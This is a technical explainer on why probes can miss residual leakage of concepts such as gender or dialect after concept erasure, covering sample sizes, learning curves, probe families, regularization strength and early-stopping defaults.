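Too little data also weakens a training adversary. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gave its adversary only 500 to 4,000 examples with gender labels. Even 500 had a significant effect on fairness, measured by comparing the model's predictions for men and women. They did not train a fresh probe on the hidden layer, so we don't know whether gender was still recoverable from it. That layer had 128 units. In the Gaussian model with d = 128 and s = 0.25, a classifier reaches 54.4% accuracy with 500 training examples and 58.1%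 with 4,000. An adversary that finds less than half of the leakage puts little pressure on the encoder to remove the rest.

### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's accuracy against the number of training examples. To draw one, the experimenter sets aside a fixed test set and trains a new probe on each of a series of training sets, each twice as large as the one before. Repeating each size with several random draws and averaging the scores reduces the noise. For the leak in the table above, the curve would look like this (gains come from unrounded accuracies):

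| Training examples | Accuracy | Gain from last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 51.4% | |
| 500 | 52.0% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 53.7% | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 54.9% | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | 56.2% | 1.3 |
| 16,000 | 57.5% | 1.2 |
| 32,000 | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| 64,000 | 59.1% | 0.6 |
| 128,000 | 59.4% | 0.4 |

If the representation contained nothing about the concept, the probe's expected accuracy on balanced groups would be 50% at every training set size, and the curve would be flat apart from noise. A curve that is still rising at the largest n therefore rules out complete erasure and means that the last score underestimates the leak. An experimenter who stops at 16,000 examples has found 7.5 points of leakage, but accuracy rose 1.2 points with the last doubling, which suggests there is more.

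When the groups are unequal, a probe's accuracy can rise with more training data without any leakage. On the biographies, a probe may score around 50% with very little data, then climb to the chance level of 53.7% as it learns to answer "man" more often. Balancing the groups removes this effect.

A flat curve near chance is weaker evidence than a rising one, since the gains in the table start small and keep growing until 8,000 examples. Someone who tried only 250, 500 and 1,000 examples would see two gains of less than a point, which is below the standard error on 1,000 test examples, and might take this for a plateau. Smaller leaks need longer curves to rule out. If the best possible accuracy is 52%, a mean-difference probe in 768 dimensions would need about 100,000 training examples to reach even 51%, and then nearly 20,000 test examples to distinguish that from chance.

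It is tempting to extrapolate the curve instead of collecting more data. Let t be the number for which Φ(t) equals the measured accuracy. Rearranging the formula gives

1/t² = 1/s² + (d/s⁴) × (1/n)

so 1/t² plotted against 1/n is a straight line, and the line meets the axis at 1/s². From exact accuracies at 1,000 and 10,000 examples, it correctly predicts a limit of 59.9%. But if the second accuracy were half a point too low, which is one standard error with 10,000 test examples, the prediction would be 58.3%. If it were half a point too high, the prediction would be 62.1%. The line also holds only for this classifier and this kind of data. Extrapolation is useful for deciding how many more examples to collect, but a poor basis for claiming that no leak remains.

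*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is a good model of the procedure. Its probes monitor a language model's internal representations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained them on seven sizes from 10 to 590 examples, with eight random draws at each size, and considered a curve saturated at the smallest size after which no further doubling gained more than 0.01 AUROC. If the last step still gained more than that, Checkervarty recorded the requirement as "more than 590". A curve measuring the highest achievable score for one concept was also still rising at the end, so Checkervarty reported its last value, 0.984, only as a lower bound. Even with eight draws, the gain between two sizes had a standard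 error of 0.005 to 0.01, so a saturation point could be off by one step.

### Published estimates for intact representations

Checkervarty's curves show that a probe needs little data when the concept is plainly there. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples and most of the harm probes at 110 to 350. None of the instruction probes saturated below 350, and two were still improving at 590. The median number of examples needed for half of the total improvement was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harm and 164 for instructions.

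The difference came mostly from the variety of the data. When the training examples were the same kind of conversation as the test examples, 7 to 11 were typically enough for half of the improvement, whatever the concept. But a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others scored 0.98 AUROC for high-stakes situations and only 0.80 for instructions. The same could happen with an erased concept. If gender leaks through one set of clues in surgeons' biographies and another in teachers', 10,000 surgeons' biographies are a poor substitute for a mixed sample, and the total number of examples will overstate how well the probe has covered each occupation.

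In the most direct study, *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined how many examples it takes to show that two probing set-ups perform differently. They measured power, the share of repeated samples in which a statistical test detects the difference, and aimed for at least 0.8. Their test sets were a quarter the size of their training sets.

Small differences between representations took many more examples to detect than large ones. Probe accuracy differed by about 13 points between BERT and a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text, and 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples were enough to detect this. When the task was telling past from present tense, BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, differed by about 3 points in the largest sample. Detecting that gap took 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples.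 Another experiment compared the original GloVe vectors with versions that had random noise added. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough to tell them apart, but with 0.03 it took up to 16,384.

An erasure test compares a probe with chance rather than with another probe, so these numbers don't transfer exactly. But they agree with the Gaussian calculation that detecting a gap of a few points takes thousands of test examples and more than ten thousand training examples. Many probing datasets are much smaller. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, some datasets have over 100,000 examples, but several have a test set of about 500. At that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.2 points.

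Zhu and colleagues also recommend training sizes based on a theoretical bound, but these are unreliable because they are far below what the bound requires. The bound depends on the number of classifiers that a probe could represent. For a probe with D weights and a threshold, each stored as one of 2³² values, they give this number as 2³² × (D + 1). Each weight can take any value whatever the others are, so the correct number is 2³² raised to the power D + 1. With this correction, their recommendation of about 22,000 examples for the damaged copy of BERT becomes roughly eight million, although 1,024 were enough in practice. The correct bound is therefore too loose to be useful for planning. The measured power results do not depend on the bound.

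### Testing for a leak after erasure

Published learning curves for probes on erased representations are hard to find. An experimenter who only wants to know whether any leak exists can test directly, without a probe, whether the representation and the concept are statistically independent. This can take less data than training an accurate classifier. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the number of examples needed to detect a difference between two d-dimensional Gaussian groups grows with √d, while the number needed to predict the group well grows with d.

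They also show that a probe's accuracy can serve as such a test, and that the number of examples it needs grows at the same rate as for the best test, but with a larger constant. For weak signals, their formulas imply that the accuracy test needs about 2.5 times as many examples as the best test. With 800 labeled examples from each group and a 5% rate of false alarms, the best test would detect the earlier leak with s = 0.25 and d = 768 about 79% of the time. A probe trained on half of the examples and tested on the rest would detect it about 40% of the time.

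Simai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on representations that they had erased with their own method, in addition to training probes on them. They computed HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent, between the representation and the concept. They then shuffled the concept labels 500 times and recomputed it, to see how large the measure gets by chance. If the real value was larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, they rejected independence. They did this on held-out tweets from two datasets with dialect as the concept, Dial-Mention and Dial-Sentiment, named for the same two tasks that Elazar and Goldberg used. For each sample size they used 20 subsamples with no tweets in common, and counted the rejections:

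| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-Mention, before erasure | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dial-Mention, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Dial-Sentiment, before erasure | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dial-Sentiment, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased representations were independent of dialect, the test would still wrongly reject about one time in 20. No rejections at 1,000 tweets is what one would expect from complete erasure. Four or more rejections in 20 tests would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and ten or more about once in a hundred million, so dialect still leaks on both datasets. Erasure removed most of the dependence, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on Dial-Mention and 67 on Dial-Sentiment. Simai and colleagues note that detecting what remains takes thousands of samples.

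If they had stopped at 1,000 tweets, they would have had 40 tests without a single rejection, and could have presented this as strong evidence of independence. Repeating an underpowered test does not help if every repetition misses the same dependence. The 20 subsamples of 5,000 contain 100,000 tweets, and one test on the whole set would be far more sensitive. The obstacle is memory, because exact HSIC compares every tweet with every other one, which for 100,000 tweets means a table of ten billion numbers.

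## Choosing the kind of probe and its regularization

A large sample doesn't help if the probe cannot express the rule linking the representation to the concept, or if its regularization is too strong for it to use that rule. The experimenter chooses the kind of classifier and the regularization strength before training. On an intact representation, almost any choice works. After erasure, the concept may survive only in a form that some probes can use, or at a scale so small that a routine regularization penalty keeps the probe from detecting it.

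### What each kind of probe can detect

A linear probe gives each number in the representation a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and answers "woman" if the total is positive. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Group |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | women |
| −1 | −1 | women |
| +1 | −1 | men |
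| −1 | +1 | men |

This is an exclusive-or pattern. Neither number alone is informative about the group, but the two together determine it, because their signs agree for women and differ for men.

With weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the probe's totals for the two kinds of women are b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average b. The log loss is convex in the total, so the average loss over these two totals is at least the loss at b. The same holds for men. The probe therefore minimizes its loss by setting both weights to zero and giving everyone the same probability. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that if every group has the same average representation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. Training on more examples only brings the fitted weights closer to zero.

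A linear rule can reach 75% accuracy here by answering "woman" only when both numbers are +1. Log loss steers training away from this rule because it is confidently wrong about the women at (−1, −1). If the log-odds of "woman" are the sum of the two numbers minus 1, the average loss is 1.00, against 0.69 for guessing. In a finite sample the fitted weights are small random numbers, so a run sometimes isolates one corner by chance. About one run in six scores 75% and about one in six scores 25%, and the average is 50% at any sample size. The same problem occurs in the earlier table with four levels, where both groups average 2.5, so a logistic probe has nothing to learn even though the best single cut scores 65%.

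Other probes solve the pattern easily. A polynomial probe of degree 2 can use the product of the two numbers, which is +1 for women and −1 for men. A multilayer network needs only two hidden units. One computes the sum of the numbers, the other computes its negative, and each replaces negative values with zero, so their outputs add up to 2 for women and 0 for men. A nearest-neighbor probe, which copies the label of the most similar training example, needs only one training example of each combination of the two numbers.

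Nearest-neighbor and decision-tree probes also have weaknesses. Suppose one number in a vector is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the other 767 vary at random with variance 1. A linear probe with enough examples classifies everyone correctly. A nearest-neighbor probe does only slightly better than chance, because the irrelevant numbers make the squared distance between two vectors vary by about 78 from pair to pair, while a difference in group adds only 4. Decision trees split on one number at a time, so they do badly when each of several hundred numbers carries a tiny share of the signal. They also struggle to find the exclusive-or pattern among many other numbers, because the first split on either relevant number brings no improvement.

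There are patterns that nearly every probe misses. If the group depended on whether the number of negative signs among ten was even or odd, polynomial probes below degree ten would learn nothing, and a nearest-neighbor probe would need examples of most of the 1,024 combinations. This is a reason to try several families of probe, as Simai and colleagues did when they used three other kinds in addition to networks. Size also matters within a family, since larger networks have recovered attributes from representations that had seemed fair when tested with smaller ones.

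On real data, linear and nonlinear probes can disagree completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE, which equalizes the groups' averages, to vectors that four image encoders computed from photographs of celebrities. The results cover 85 pairs of attributes:

| Probe after erasure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the examples used to fit the erasure | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new examples | 0.538 to 0.554 |
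| Multilayer network, tested on new examples | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data is not evidence of erasure, because LEACE makes the class averages equal on that data by construction. On new photographs the averages differ slightly, which gives the linear probe a small difference it can use. The network recovers most of the information that the linear probe cannot express.

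### Erasing gender from a kernel's features

A kernel measures the similarity between two representations and equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each representation. A kernel probe is linear in those features and usually nonlinear in the representation. For a representation (a, b), the degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to a list containing a, b, a², b², ab and a constant. The Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two representations, corresponds to an infinite list.

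In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether there is a kernel whose features contain all the information about gender, so that removing it there would defeat every probe. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, judged by each word's position along the direction from *he* to *she*. They approximated each kernel's feature list with 1,024 features, then trained a linear predictor of gender in competition with a projection that deletes one direction from the features. This worked within the feature space, where a linear classifier trained on the cleaned features was right 50.59% of the time, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the majority class.

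People who use word vectors need them in their original form, so Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a network to produce altered 300-number vectors whose kernel features match the cleaned ones. They fitted probes to 7,350 altered vectors and tested them on 4,500. Most of the probes were support vector machines, which are kernel classifiers that look for a wide margin between the groups. One was a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Before erasure, every kernel gave more than 99% accuracy. Afterward, the results depended on whether the probe used the same kernel, with the same settings, as the erasure:

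| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe, other settings | Gaussian probe, other settings | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 97% |

Each figure averages four runs, and the matched column also averages several settings of each kernel. Mixing all the kernels did not improve protection, and the network still scored 97%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept remains an open problem.

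Erasure against one kernel can fail against another because different kernels use different features. Suppose the representation is a single number. For women it is +1 or −1 equally often. For men it is 0 half the time, and +√2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. In both groups the number averages 0, its square averages 1 and its cube averages 0. The features of a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3 therefore have the same averages in both groups, and by the LEACE theorem a probe with such a kernel learns nothing about gender. The fourth power averages 1 for women and 2 for men, and a degree-4 probe can separate the groups perfectly. Akbari and colleagues make the same objection to earlier kernel methods. Erasure in one kernel's feature space protects only against probes that are linear in those features, unless the features are approximately Gaussian.

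Different features can't explain all of the results, however. Every degree-3 polynomial kernel with a positive constant has the same features, namely all products of up to three of the vector's numbers, and the settings only change how heavily the kernel weights them. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender with a degree-3 kernel at γ = 0.05, where γ multiplies the dot product. A probe with the same kernel then scored 49%, while a degree-3 probe with γ = 0.5 scored 98% on the same vectors. The first probe could have represented the second probe's rule, but at γ = 0.05 the products of three numbers have about a thirtieth of the scale they have at γ = 0.5. The first probe would therefore have needed much larger weights, which the penalty on weights discourages.

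The matched results vary as this explanation predicts. With Gaussian kernels, accuracy was 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at γ = 0.15 and 89% at γ = 0.2. The published probe settings include each kernel's parameters but no penalty strength, so the software's default presumably applied throughout. At least some of the protection against a matching kernel therefore came from the probe's regularization.

### Too little regularization and too much

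A probe with too little regularization fits accidents of its training sample. Take the earlier leak with s = 0.25 in 768 numbers. For an unpenalized probe that also estimates how the numbers vary together, the mean-difference formula gains an extra factor:

accuracy ≈ Φ( s² √(1 − d/n) / √(s² + d/n) )

As n falls toward d, the factor √(1 − d/n) approaches zero and accuracy approaches chance. With 800 training examples, the unpenalized probe scores 50.5%, and the mean-difference probe, which is the limit of a very strong penalty, scores 52.5%.

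Kernel probes can fail in the same way. If γ is very large, a Gaussian kernel treats every representation as similar only to itself, so the probe memorizes its training labels and can't generalize to new examples. Akbari and colleagues limit the size of the functions in their dependence measure because a complex enough function could otherwise make two independent variables appear dependent in any finite sample.

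Too much regularization can also bring accuracy down to chance. This probably happened to the sigmoid probe in the kernel study. Its kernel was tanh(0.01 × dot product), which for vectors of length about 1 is nearly the linear kernel divided by 100. Dividing the kernel by 100 has the same effect on a support vector machine as making the regularization penalty 100 times stronger. The sigmoid probe scored 49% after every kind of erasure, with no variation between runs, which suggests that it gave every word the same label. The linear probe scored between 54% and 65% on the same vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised that the sigmoid probe did worse.

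### Why a penalty suppresses weak directions

Ridge regression, a linear probe with a squared loss, makes the effect easy to calculate. Let y be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Suppose the representation's directions are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and its own variance v. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

average of (y − score)² + k × (sum of squared weights)

where the score is the sum of each weight times its number x, and k is the penalty. Setting the slope for one weight to zero gives w(v + k) = average of x·y. If r is the correlation between x and y, that average is r√v, so

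w = r√v / (v + k)

The direction adds w·x to the score. The standard deviation of w·x is w√v, so the typical size of the contribution is

r × v / (v + k)

Without a penalty, a direction contributes r regardless of its variance v. A penalty shrinks that contribution, and shrinks it more when v is small compared with k. For r = 0.2 and k = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 contributes 0.198, and one with variance 0.0001 contributes 0.002. The penalty removes 1% of the first direction's contribution and 99% of the second's, although both have the same correlation with gender.

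The score also contains noise. With n training examples, a direction unrelated to gender correlates with it by chance at about 1/√n. Together, 768 such directions with variance 1 contribute noise of about √(768/n), which is 0.09 at n = 100,000. A contribution of 0.198 is larger than this noise, and the probe's accuracy is 57.4%, close to the best possible 58.1%. A contribution of 0.002 is much smaller than the noise, and accuracy is 50.2%. On the 99,335 test biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues, this accuracy would be only about one standard error above chance.

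Erasure can easily leave directions in which a concept's signal is weak but still present, because shrinking a signal is often easier than deleting it. Simai and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before computing HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, because otherwise the encoder could lower HSIC by producing shorter vectors. Akbari and colleagues also normalize, and found that rescaling each vector worked better than rescaling each feature. However, scaling whole vectors still allows one direction to shrink relative to the others.

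### Rescaling the features

The usual remedy is to divide each number by its standard deviation, measured on the training examples. The variance of the weak direction then becomes 1, its contribution returns to 0.198, and accuracy rises from 50.2% to 57.4%. Reducing the penalty instead, with k = 0.00001 and no rescaling, gives an accuracy of 57.3%.

Rescaling also enlarges small numbers that carry no information. Suppose one of 100 directions with variance 1 carries a signal with r = 0.2, and another 668 directions have variance 0.0001 and carry no information. With 10,000 examples and k = 0.01, the penalty suppresses the 668 empty directions and the probe scores about 57%. After rescaling, each empty direction adds as much noise as each of the others, and the score falls to about 55%. With 100,000 examples, the drop is much smaller. An experimenter with few examples per dimension should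 therefore train the probe both with and without rescaling.

Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also enlarge rounding errors. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) faced a related problem in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. They projected out a direction, which should have made one of their model's scores constant, but rounding errors could still have produced a spurious ranking of the examples. They therefore set the score to that constant in their code.

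Rescaling each number works only if the weak direction coincides with one of the numbers. Suppose the two numbers are A + 0.01B and A − 0.01B, where A and B have variance 1 and only B is related to gender. Each number has a variance of about 1, so dividing by the standard deviation changes almost nothing. The signal is in the direction of their difference, which has a variance of 0.0002. To scale up that direction, the experimenter has to find the directions in which the data vary independently and rescale those, which is called whitening. Whitening requires many more examples than dimensions because the smallest variances have to be estimated accurately.

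In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, even this would not have helped a linear probe. Their small model compresses 16 input features, each present 10% of the time, into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 such models to stop reporting one feature while continuing to report the rest, and let the encoder change as well as the output layer. The length of the feature's contribution to the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. They then trained probes on 4,096 examples to detect whether the feature was present, after rescaling the numbers for the linear probe:

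| Probe | AUROC, encoder fixed | AUROC, encoder free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Boosted decision trees, noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

Fifteen other features share the four numbers, so no direction contains only the suppressed one. The trees probably used a rule that no linear probe can express. In about 21% of inputs, all the other features are absent, and the four numbers are then exactly zero unless the suppressed feature is present. Checking for tiny nonzero values in these cases would alone give an AUROC of about 0.68. The added noise, at 10% of the numbers' typical size, hides these values, and the trees then drop to chance. Someone with the exact vectors can still recover the feature.

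### Weight decay, dropout and bottlenecks

Few experimenters fit ridge regressions, but the common ways of regularizing a neural probe have similar effects. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which is equivalent to a ridge penalty under plain gradient descent. Weight decay may appear harmless on an intact representation. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with and without weight decay, and the loss curves were nearly the same. The ridge formula predicts this for signals with a large variance. The same amount of weight decay could still shrink a probe's response to a signal with a variance of 0.0001 almost to zero.

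Dropout sets a random share p of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that in linear models it acts like a ridge penalty whose strength depends on p and on the average squared size of each input. With a squared loss, the penalty on an input with variance v is v × p/(1 − p). If the inputs are uncorrelated, substituting this for k gives every direction a contribution of r × (1 − p), whatever its variance, so dropout doesn't shrink weak directions more than others.

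Dropout does suppress a small difference between two large numbers. In the example with A and B, the difference has a variance of 0.0002, but each input has a variance of about 1, and the penalty scales with the input variance. With p = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.11, and the contribution of B falls by a factor of more than 500. Whitening the inputs prevents this, but rescaling them does not. Deeper networks are harder to analyze. When *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* replaced dropout with the best-fitting ridge penalty in networks that classify handwritten digits, the retrained networks did not reproduce the original test performance.

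A bottleneck, a hidden layer with few units, directly limits the functions a probe can represent. A network with one hidden unit can only rank representations along a single direction, so it does no better than a linear probe on the exclusive-or pattern. Two units are enough in principle, but training such a small network often gets stuck, and a wider one learns the pattern more reliably.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear method to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained two classifiers together. One sorted each erased vector into one of K categories, and the other predicted gender from the category alone, so K acted much like the width of a bottleneck. With K = 2, the pair recovered only some of the gender information in the original vectors. With 4 to 8 categories, it recovered almost all of it. The boundary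 between any two categories is straight, but several straight boundaries together can mark out regions such as the four corners of the exclusive-or pattern.

Researchers have paid less attention to weight decay and dropout in this setting. Published comparisons tend to use intact representations, or vary the regularization of the training adversary rather than of the fresh probe.

### How the failures appear in training and held-out curves

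A probe from too simple a family has similarly low accuracy on training and held-out examples. On the exclusive-or pattern with plenty of data, a linear probe's average training loss stays near 0.69, the loss of guessing between two equal groups. Adding examples or weakening the penalty doesn't lower this loss, but switching to a different kind of probe does.

If the penalty is too weak, the probe can fit every training example and still score near 50% on held-out ones. Held-out loss often rises above 0.69 because the probe assigns high probability to wrong labels. The gap between training and held-out accuracy narrows as the number of training examples grows.

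Too strong a penalty is the easiest failure to misread. These are approximate accuracies for the ridge example with r = 0.2 in a direction of variance 0.0001, 768 uninformative directions of variance 1, and 100,000 training examples:

| Penalty, k | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 53.7% | 50.2% |
| 0.001 | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.0001 | 58.4% | 56.0% |
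| 0.00001 | 58.8% | 57.3% |

At k = 0.01, the probe's held-out accuracy is at chance (50%), 3.5 points below its training accuracy. Weakening the penalty by a factor of 1,000 raises held-out accuracy to 57.3%. Strengthening it, the usual response to what looks like overfitting, would leave held-out accuracy at 50%. The gap between training and held-out accuracy comes from chance correlations in the 768 uninformative directions, whose variance is so large that the penalty hardly affects them.

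If the weak direction carried no information, training accuracy would be about 53.5% and held-out accuracy 50% at every penalty in the table. At k = 0.01, the results are therefore almost the same whether the concept is absent or recoverable with 58% accuracy. The two cases can be distinguished only at lower penalties, where both accuracies rise if the concept is recoverable.

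## How long to train the probe and how widely to search its settings

A suitable probe with enough examples and a sensible penalty can still miss a leak if its training ends too soon. Learning a weak leak barely changes the loss, so experimenters and their software can easily mistake slow progress for no progress. A long run can also fail because of a bad learning rate or unlucky starting weights, so experimenters need to try many settings.

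### How little a weak leak lowers the loss

Most neural probes train by lowering their log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With two equally common groups, guessing gives p = 1/2 every time and a loss of ln 2, or 0.6931. Suppose a probe always gives its preferred group a probability of 1/2 + e, and is right that often. Its loss is

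−(1/2 + e) ln(1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) ln(1/2 − e) ≈ ln 2 − 2e²

Because e is squared, halving the leak divides the gain by four:

| Probe accuracy | Log loss | Gain over guessing | Gain per epoch, if spread over 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.6923 | 0.0008 | 0.000016 |
| 54% | 0.6899 | 0.0032 | 0.000064 |
| 56% | 0.6859 | 0.0072 | 0.000144 |
| 60% | 0.6730 | 0.0201 | 0.000403 |

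A training log that shows two decimals reads 0.69 at every accuracy from 50% to 56%.

A probe with accurate probabilities lowers its loss by at least 2e², and sometimes by much more. Suppose 4% of biographies contain a phrase that reveals the subject's gender with certainty, and the rest reveal nothing. A probe that learns the phrase also scores 52%, but its loss falls by 0.04 × 0.693 = 0.028, about 35 times as much. The hard case is a faint signal spread over all the examples, which is also what erasure tends to leave if it removes the obvious clues first.

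### Default stopping rules

Training software often ends a run when the loss stops improving by some minimum amount, called the tolerance. *MLPClassifier*, a neural-network classifier in the Python library scikit-learn, has one hidden layer of 100 units and a limit of 200 epochs by default. It stops earlier if the training loss fails to improve by more than 0.0001 for ten epochs in a row.

A probe that learns a 52% leak steadily over 50 epochs lowers its loss by 0.000016 per epoch, about a sixth of the 0.0001 tolerance. In Debian's *_multilayer_perceptron.py*, an archived copy of the library's code from an older release, the code adds one to a counter after each epoch unless the loss is at least 0.0001 below the best loss so far. It then updates the best loss after any gain, so small gains never add up to 0.0001. The counter passes ten at the end of epoch 12, and training halts with the probe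 at about 51% accuracy, which 1,000 test examples can't distinguish from chance. The code warns the user if a run reaches the 200-epoch limit without converging, but not when it halts at epoch 12.

The same tolerance hides larger leaks if the probe learns them more slowly. A steady gain of 0.0001 per epoch adds up to 0.005 over 50 epochs, which corresponds to 55% accuracy, and to 0.02 over the full 200 epochs, which corresponds to 60%. If the probe would learn a leak evenly over 200 epochs and end below 60% accuracy, its gain therefore falls below the tolerance at every epoch.

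In real training, progress is usually fastest at the start, and a flexible network also lowers its training loss by memorizing examples, which keeps the run going. The risk of stopping too early is greatest with a small probe, a large training set and a low learning rate, because the probe then memorizes little and can lower the loss only by using the leaked concept information.

Other software counts small gains correctly by letting them add up across epochs. The code in DagsHub's *early stopping* updates the best score only when the improvement exceeds the minimum. If the score improves by 0.000016 per epoch, the total gain exceeds a minimum of 0.0001 after seven epochs, so a run with a patience of ten epochs continues.

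For linear probes, the default stopping rule can be even stricter. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier* has a default tolerance of 0.001 and a patience of five epochs. With log loss, the entire gain from a 52% leak is 0.0008, which is smaller than the improvement the classifier requires from a single epoch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, scikit-learn's guide to this classifier, explains that the tolerance is absolute, so it doesn't shrink when there is less to learn.

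The simplest remedy is to turn off the early-stopping rule by setting the tolerance to zero and the patience to the maximum number of epochs. The experimenter then trains the probe for a fixed number of epochs and repeats the run with twice as many. If held-out accuracy is higher after the longer run, the first run was too short.

### Stopping on validation accuracy

Early stopping usually halts training when accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving, to keep the probe from fitting noise. With this option on, scikit-learn sets aside 10% of the training data and stops when validation accuracy has not improved by at least 0.0001 for ten epochs in a row. With 10,000 training examples, the validation set has 1,000, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.6 points. That is 160 times the 0.0001 threshold, so while the probe is still learning a weak trace of the concept,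 chance determines when training stops.

On 1,000 examples, a new record means at least one more correct answer than the previous best, and the run stops after 11 epochs without a new record. If the scores were pure noise, independent from one epoch to the next, the first score would remain the record for the following 11 epochs in one run out of 12, and about half of all runs would end by epoch 19. Successive scores are correlated in practice, so the figures will differ. A probe that needed 50 epochs to reach 52% would be at about 51.2% by epoch 19, a rise smaller than the standard error. The code also restores the weights from the record epoch, which may have scored highest by chance.

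Monitoring validation loss instead of accuracy does not solve the problem. For a probe at 52% accuracy, the expected gain in log loss is 0.0008, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.0013 on 1,000 examples. A larger validation set helps. It also helps to train for the full time, save copies of the probe along the way (for example, after 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs), and compare them at the end, because comparing four copies instead of 200 leaves fewer chances for one to score well by luck.

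### Slow directions and learning rates

The ridge regression example in the last section had a signal with correlation r = 0.2 in a direction of variance v = 0.0001, along with 768 uninformative directions of variance 1 and 100,000 training examples. Suppose the experimenter drops the penalty and trains the probe by gradient descent from zero weights, computing each step on the whole training set, so that one step is one epoch. If the loss is half the average squared error and the step size is η, the direction's contribution to the score after t steps is

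r × (1 − (1 − ηv)^t)

A direction with variance 1 approaches its full contribution within about 1/η steps, and the weak direction takes 10,000 times as long. With η = 0.1:

| Steps | Contribution of the weak direction | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 51.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.126 | 56.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 57.4% |

The weak direction never lowers the loss by more than 0.0000004 per step, so any ordinary stopping rule would end the run thousands of steps before the leak became visible. The result after 1,000 steps is almost the same as with a ridge penalty of k = 0.01. In general, stopping after t steps acts much like a penalty of 1/(ηt), so removing the penalty and training briefly has much the same effect as keeping one.

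A higher learning rate helps only up to a point, because gradient descent becomes unstable when η exceeds about 2 divided by the largest variance. In this example, that limits the speed-up to less than 20 times. Rescaling each number to variance 1 helps far more, since the weak direction then reaches its full contribution in about 100 steps. The Adam optimizer, the default in scikit-learn's neural network, has a similar effect because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Both rescaling and Adam help much less when the signal is in the small difference between two large numbers.

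The scikit-learn guide recommends scaling the data and suggests, as a first guess, training on about one million examples in total, which is ten epochs for a training set of 100,000. That length is reasonable for ordinary classification, but a probe used to detect traces of an erased concept may need more.

### Signals that appear after a plateau

Networks with hidden layers can stay at chance for a long time and then improve quickly. A minimal example is a probe that multiplies a number x by a weight a, and the result by a second weight b. Let x be +1 or −1, and suppose it matches the group 52% of the time, so its correlation with the group is r = 0.04. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so when both weights start small, both barely move. If they start equal, their product p = a·b follows

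dp/dt = 2p(r − p)

The product p grows logistically, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at r. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, the product takes about 4,700 steps to reach a tenth of its final value and 7,500 to reach half. If x matches the group 75% of the time instead, the product reaches half of its final value after only 850 steps. A weaker leak therefore produces both a longer initial plateau and a smaller final gain. A patience of ten epochs that suits the original representation may be much too short for the erased one.

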